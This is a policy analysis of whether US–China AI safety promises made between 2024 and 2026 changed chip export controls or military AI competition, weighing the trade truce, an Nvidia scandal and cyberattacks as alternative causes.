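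China was not among the five countries that voted no, but it is not a strong supporter of limits. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) listed China as favouring a ban on use only, which would let it develop and stockpile the weapons. China has also defined the weapons it would ban very narrowly. One feature it listed in a 2018 paper was that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started, and few generals would want a weapon like that.

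### Before and after each promise

| Commitment | Competition | Before | After | Likelier cause of any change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Commercial | US chip controls in 2022 and 2023 | Three more US rules; China bans mineral exports to the United States | Rules already in preparation; end of Biden's term |
| | Military | US backs nonbinding declarations on military AI | US votes against a UN resolution on autonomous weapons in 2025 | Change of president |
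| Beijing, May 2026 | Commercial | Trade truce; H200 sales allowed | Truce holds; no new controls by early June | The truce |
| | Military | Large US request for autonomous systems | US order to adopt military AI faster | Existing plans |
| Washington, September 2026 | Commercial | Truce | Truce extended; US restricts remote access to chips | Trade talks; the Nvidia scandal |
| | Military | Senior commanders resume contact | More crisis talks; US announces a drone command | Better relations; existing drone plans |
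| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Commercial | New US chip rule and supply chain declaration | China extends minerals pause; US plans a tariff | Trade talks |
| | Military | US wants five years of talks on nonbinding rules | US accepts two years, with legal status open | Bargaining in Geneva |

### Did any restraint spread?

The best candidate for an effect on military competition is a planned memorandum on crisis communication between the Chinese and US militaries. China's Foreign Ministry announced in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) that the two militaries would conclude it "as soon as possible". The same document includes the AI incident channel, and both are ways to stop an accident from becoming a conflict. Working out how to report a rogue AI agent might well have led officials to consider how to report a drone collision.

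But the memorandum has a longer history than the AI dialogue. The two militaries signed memoranda on safe encounters and advance notice of major activities in 2014. Their crisis communication working group first met in 2020 and held its fourth session on 2–3 November 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The latest improvement in relations also began before the AI dialogue. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that the two defence chiefs agreed in the autumn of 2025, around the time of the trade truce, to set up military channels. So the truce may have helped produce both the memorandum and the AI channel.

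The American commitment is also uncertain. United Daily News' *中美兩軍擬簽危機溝通備忘錄* points out that the White House left the memorandum out of its list of summit results. Kommersant's *SCMP*, citing the South China Morning Post, reported in mid-November that China had proposed the memorandum and that the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about its scope. Neither government seems to have announced a signature since.

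Another possible effect is that the promises widened, from nuclear weapons in Lima in 2024 to major military actions in Shenzhen in 2026. If the first promise made the second possible, it led to wider restraint. The Lima promise at least gave experts a starting point for further work.

The Shenzhen promise may owe more to events in the autumn of 2026 than to Lima. Conventional weapons were on the agenda well before Lima, since the United States published a declaration on all military uses of AI in 2023. American policy also moved away from restraint between Lima and Shenzhen. The United States endorsed international statements on responsible military AI in 2023 and 2024, but at a summit in Spain in February 2026, neither it nor China joined the roughly 35 governments that endorsed the next one. If Lima had started a steady widening of restraint, that summit would have been an easy place for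 the two countries to show it.

The American concession in Geneva is a third possible effect of the commitments, but the evidence for it is weaker. The United States had wanted five years of talks that could produce only nonbinding rules, but it accepted two years and left open whether the rules would be binding. Trump's understanding with Xi might have made this compromise easier to accept. However, the Geneva convention works by consensus, so a compromise between the chairman's proposal and the American one was likely anyway. The delegates reached it after an all-night session, and there are no reports that anyone mentioned Shenzhen.

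### Did the promises make anything worse?

The sequence of events could just as easily support the opposite view, that safety promises intensify competition. A chip rule followed Lima, an order to speed up military AI followed Beijing, and a drone command and another chip rule followed Washington.

Substitution is unlikely, because there is no sign that any of the four promises stopped a programme. The June memorandum makes risk compensation a little more plausible, because it combines faster adoption with requirements for controllable systems. But those requirements came from the American government's own policy, and the two countries had not yet exchanged any safety methods.

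Political compensation is harder to dismiss. In 1972 the American defence secretary said he would support the SALT I freeze only if Congress funded new weapons. The chip rule of November 2026 may have served a similar purpose by reassuring critics of China before Trump promised "joint guardrails" with Xi. The Treasury helped write the rule and also led the AI talks, so the same people could have arranged both. But nobody has reported such a bargain, and a better explanation for the rule was in the news at the time.

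The rival AI groupings also give little evidence that competition intensified. China proposed its own AI organisation in July 2025, and Pax Silica dates from December 2025. Both were under way while the official AI talks were frozen.

### The truce, the scandal, the attacks and the voters

The trade truce explains most of the restraint between November 2025 and November 2026. The two began at the same time, and CNAS describes officials who held back measures to protect the truce. The truce doesn't explain the chip rule of 16 November, which put it at some risk.

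The rule probably came when it did because a scandal at Nvidia had weakened the people most likely to resist it. Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive, resigned days before the rule came out, after admitting an affair with a woman who may be a Chinese spy. The Vanguard USA adds that she had links to Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer that the US government had reportedly wanted to blacklist. Huang and Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had favoured selling chips to China, while Bessent was more hawkish.

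But the idea predated the scandal. The National Law Review calls the rule "long-awaited", and the bureau had already supported a bill in Congress on remote access. So the rule might still have come without the scandal, but later and perhaps in a milder form. It is impossible to tell whether the AI talks would then have delayed it further.

AI-enabled cyberattacks also complicate the comparison, because they give governments a reason both to cooperate and to compete. Bessent has cited them to defend the American lead. Trump announced the "joint guardrails" during a series of technology outages in the United States that had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. "Problem is, it may be too super," he said of AI. Fear of cyberattacks could therefore lead a government to make a promise and impose a restriction in the same month, and an observer might wrongly conclude that one had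 caused the other.

Domestic politics similarly gave both governments reasons for caution about AI without ending their competition. In the November midterm elections, voters of both parties opposed new data centres, which gave Trump a reason to sound more careful about AI. He still promised to build more data centres, and said he wanted to sell China only "older chips". In China, the head of the security service warned in September that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party control. The Los Angeles Times quoted an American official as saying this reflected private thinking inside Xi's government. That fear may explain China's interest in talks, even if its view of the United States had not changed.

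### How little four promises can show

Chance could easily have produced this record. Between the Lima and Shenzhen summits, the largest American steps against Chinese technology were the chip rules of December 2024 and January 2025, the restriction on Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, the Affiliates Rule in September 2025, and the rule of November 2026. A day picked at random from those two years had about a one-in-three chance of being followed by one of these steps within 60 days.

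A major tightening followed two of the first three promises, those made in Lima and Washington, within 60 days. If the leaders had made the three promises on random days, the chance of this happening after at least two of them would be about one in four. Counting smaller steps, such as adding individual companies to blacklists, would make that chance higher.

The four promises also can't be treated as four separate tests, because three came within about six months, from the same two leaders, under the same truce. Lima is the only one from another American administration, and it covered the narrowest subject. It's too early to judge Shenzhen, since only about two weeks have passed. An army that decided to add a human check to its drones in response would need months to write the order and might never publish it.

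The year without AI talks is a useful but imperfect comparison, because trade relations changed so much in 2025 that they could have hidden a modest benefit or harm from a safety dialogue. It mainly shows that the two countries could both escalate and ease their competition without such a dialogue.

Two rounds of chip controls came within two months of a promise, so promises of this kind don't reliably prevent major new controls. A promise could still have delayed or softened a measure that nobody outside government heard about. Neither country has yet published a military budget drawn up after the 2026 promises, so even a large effect on weapons can't be ruled out.
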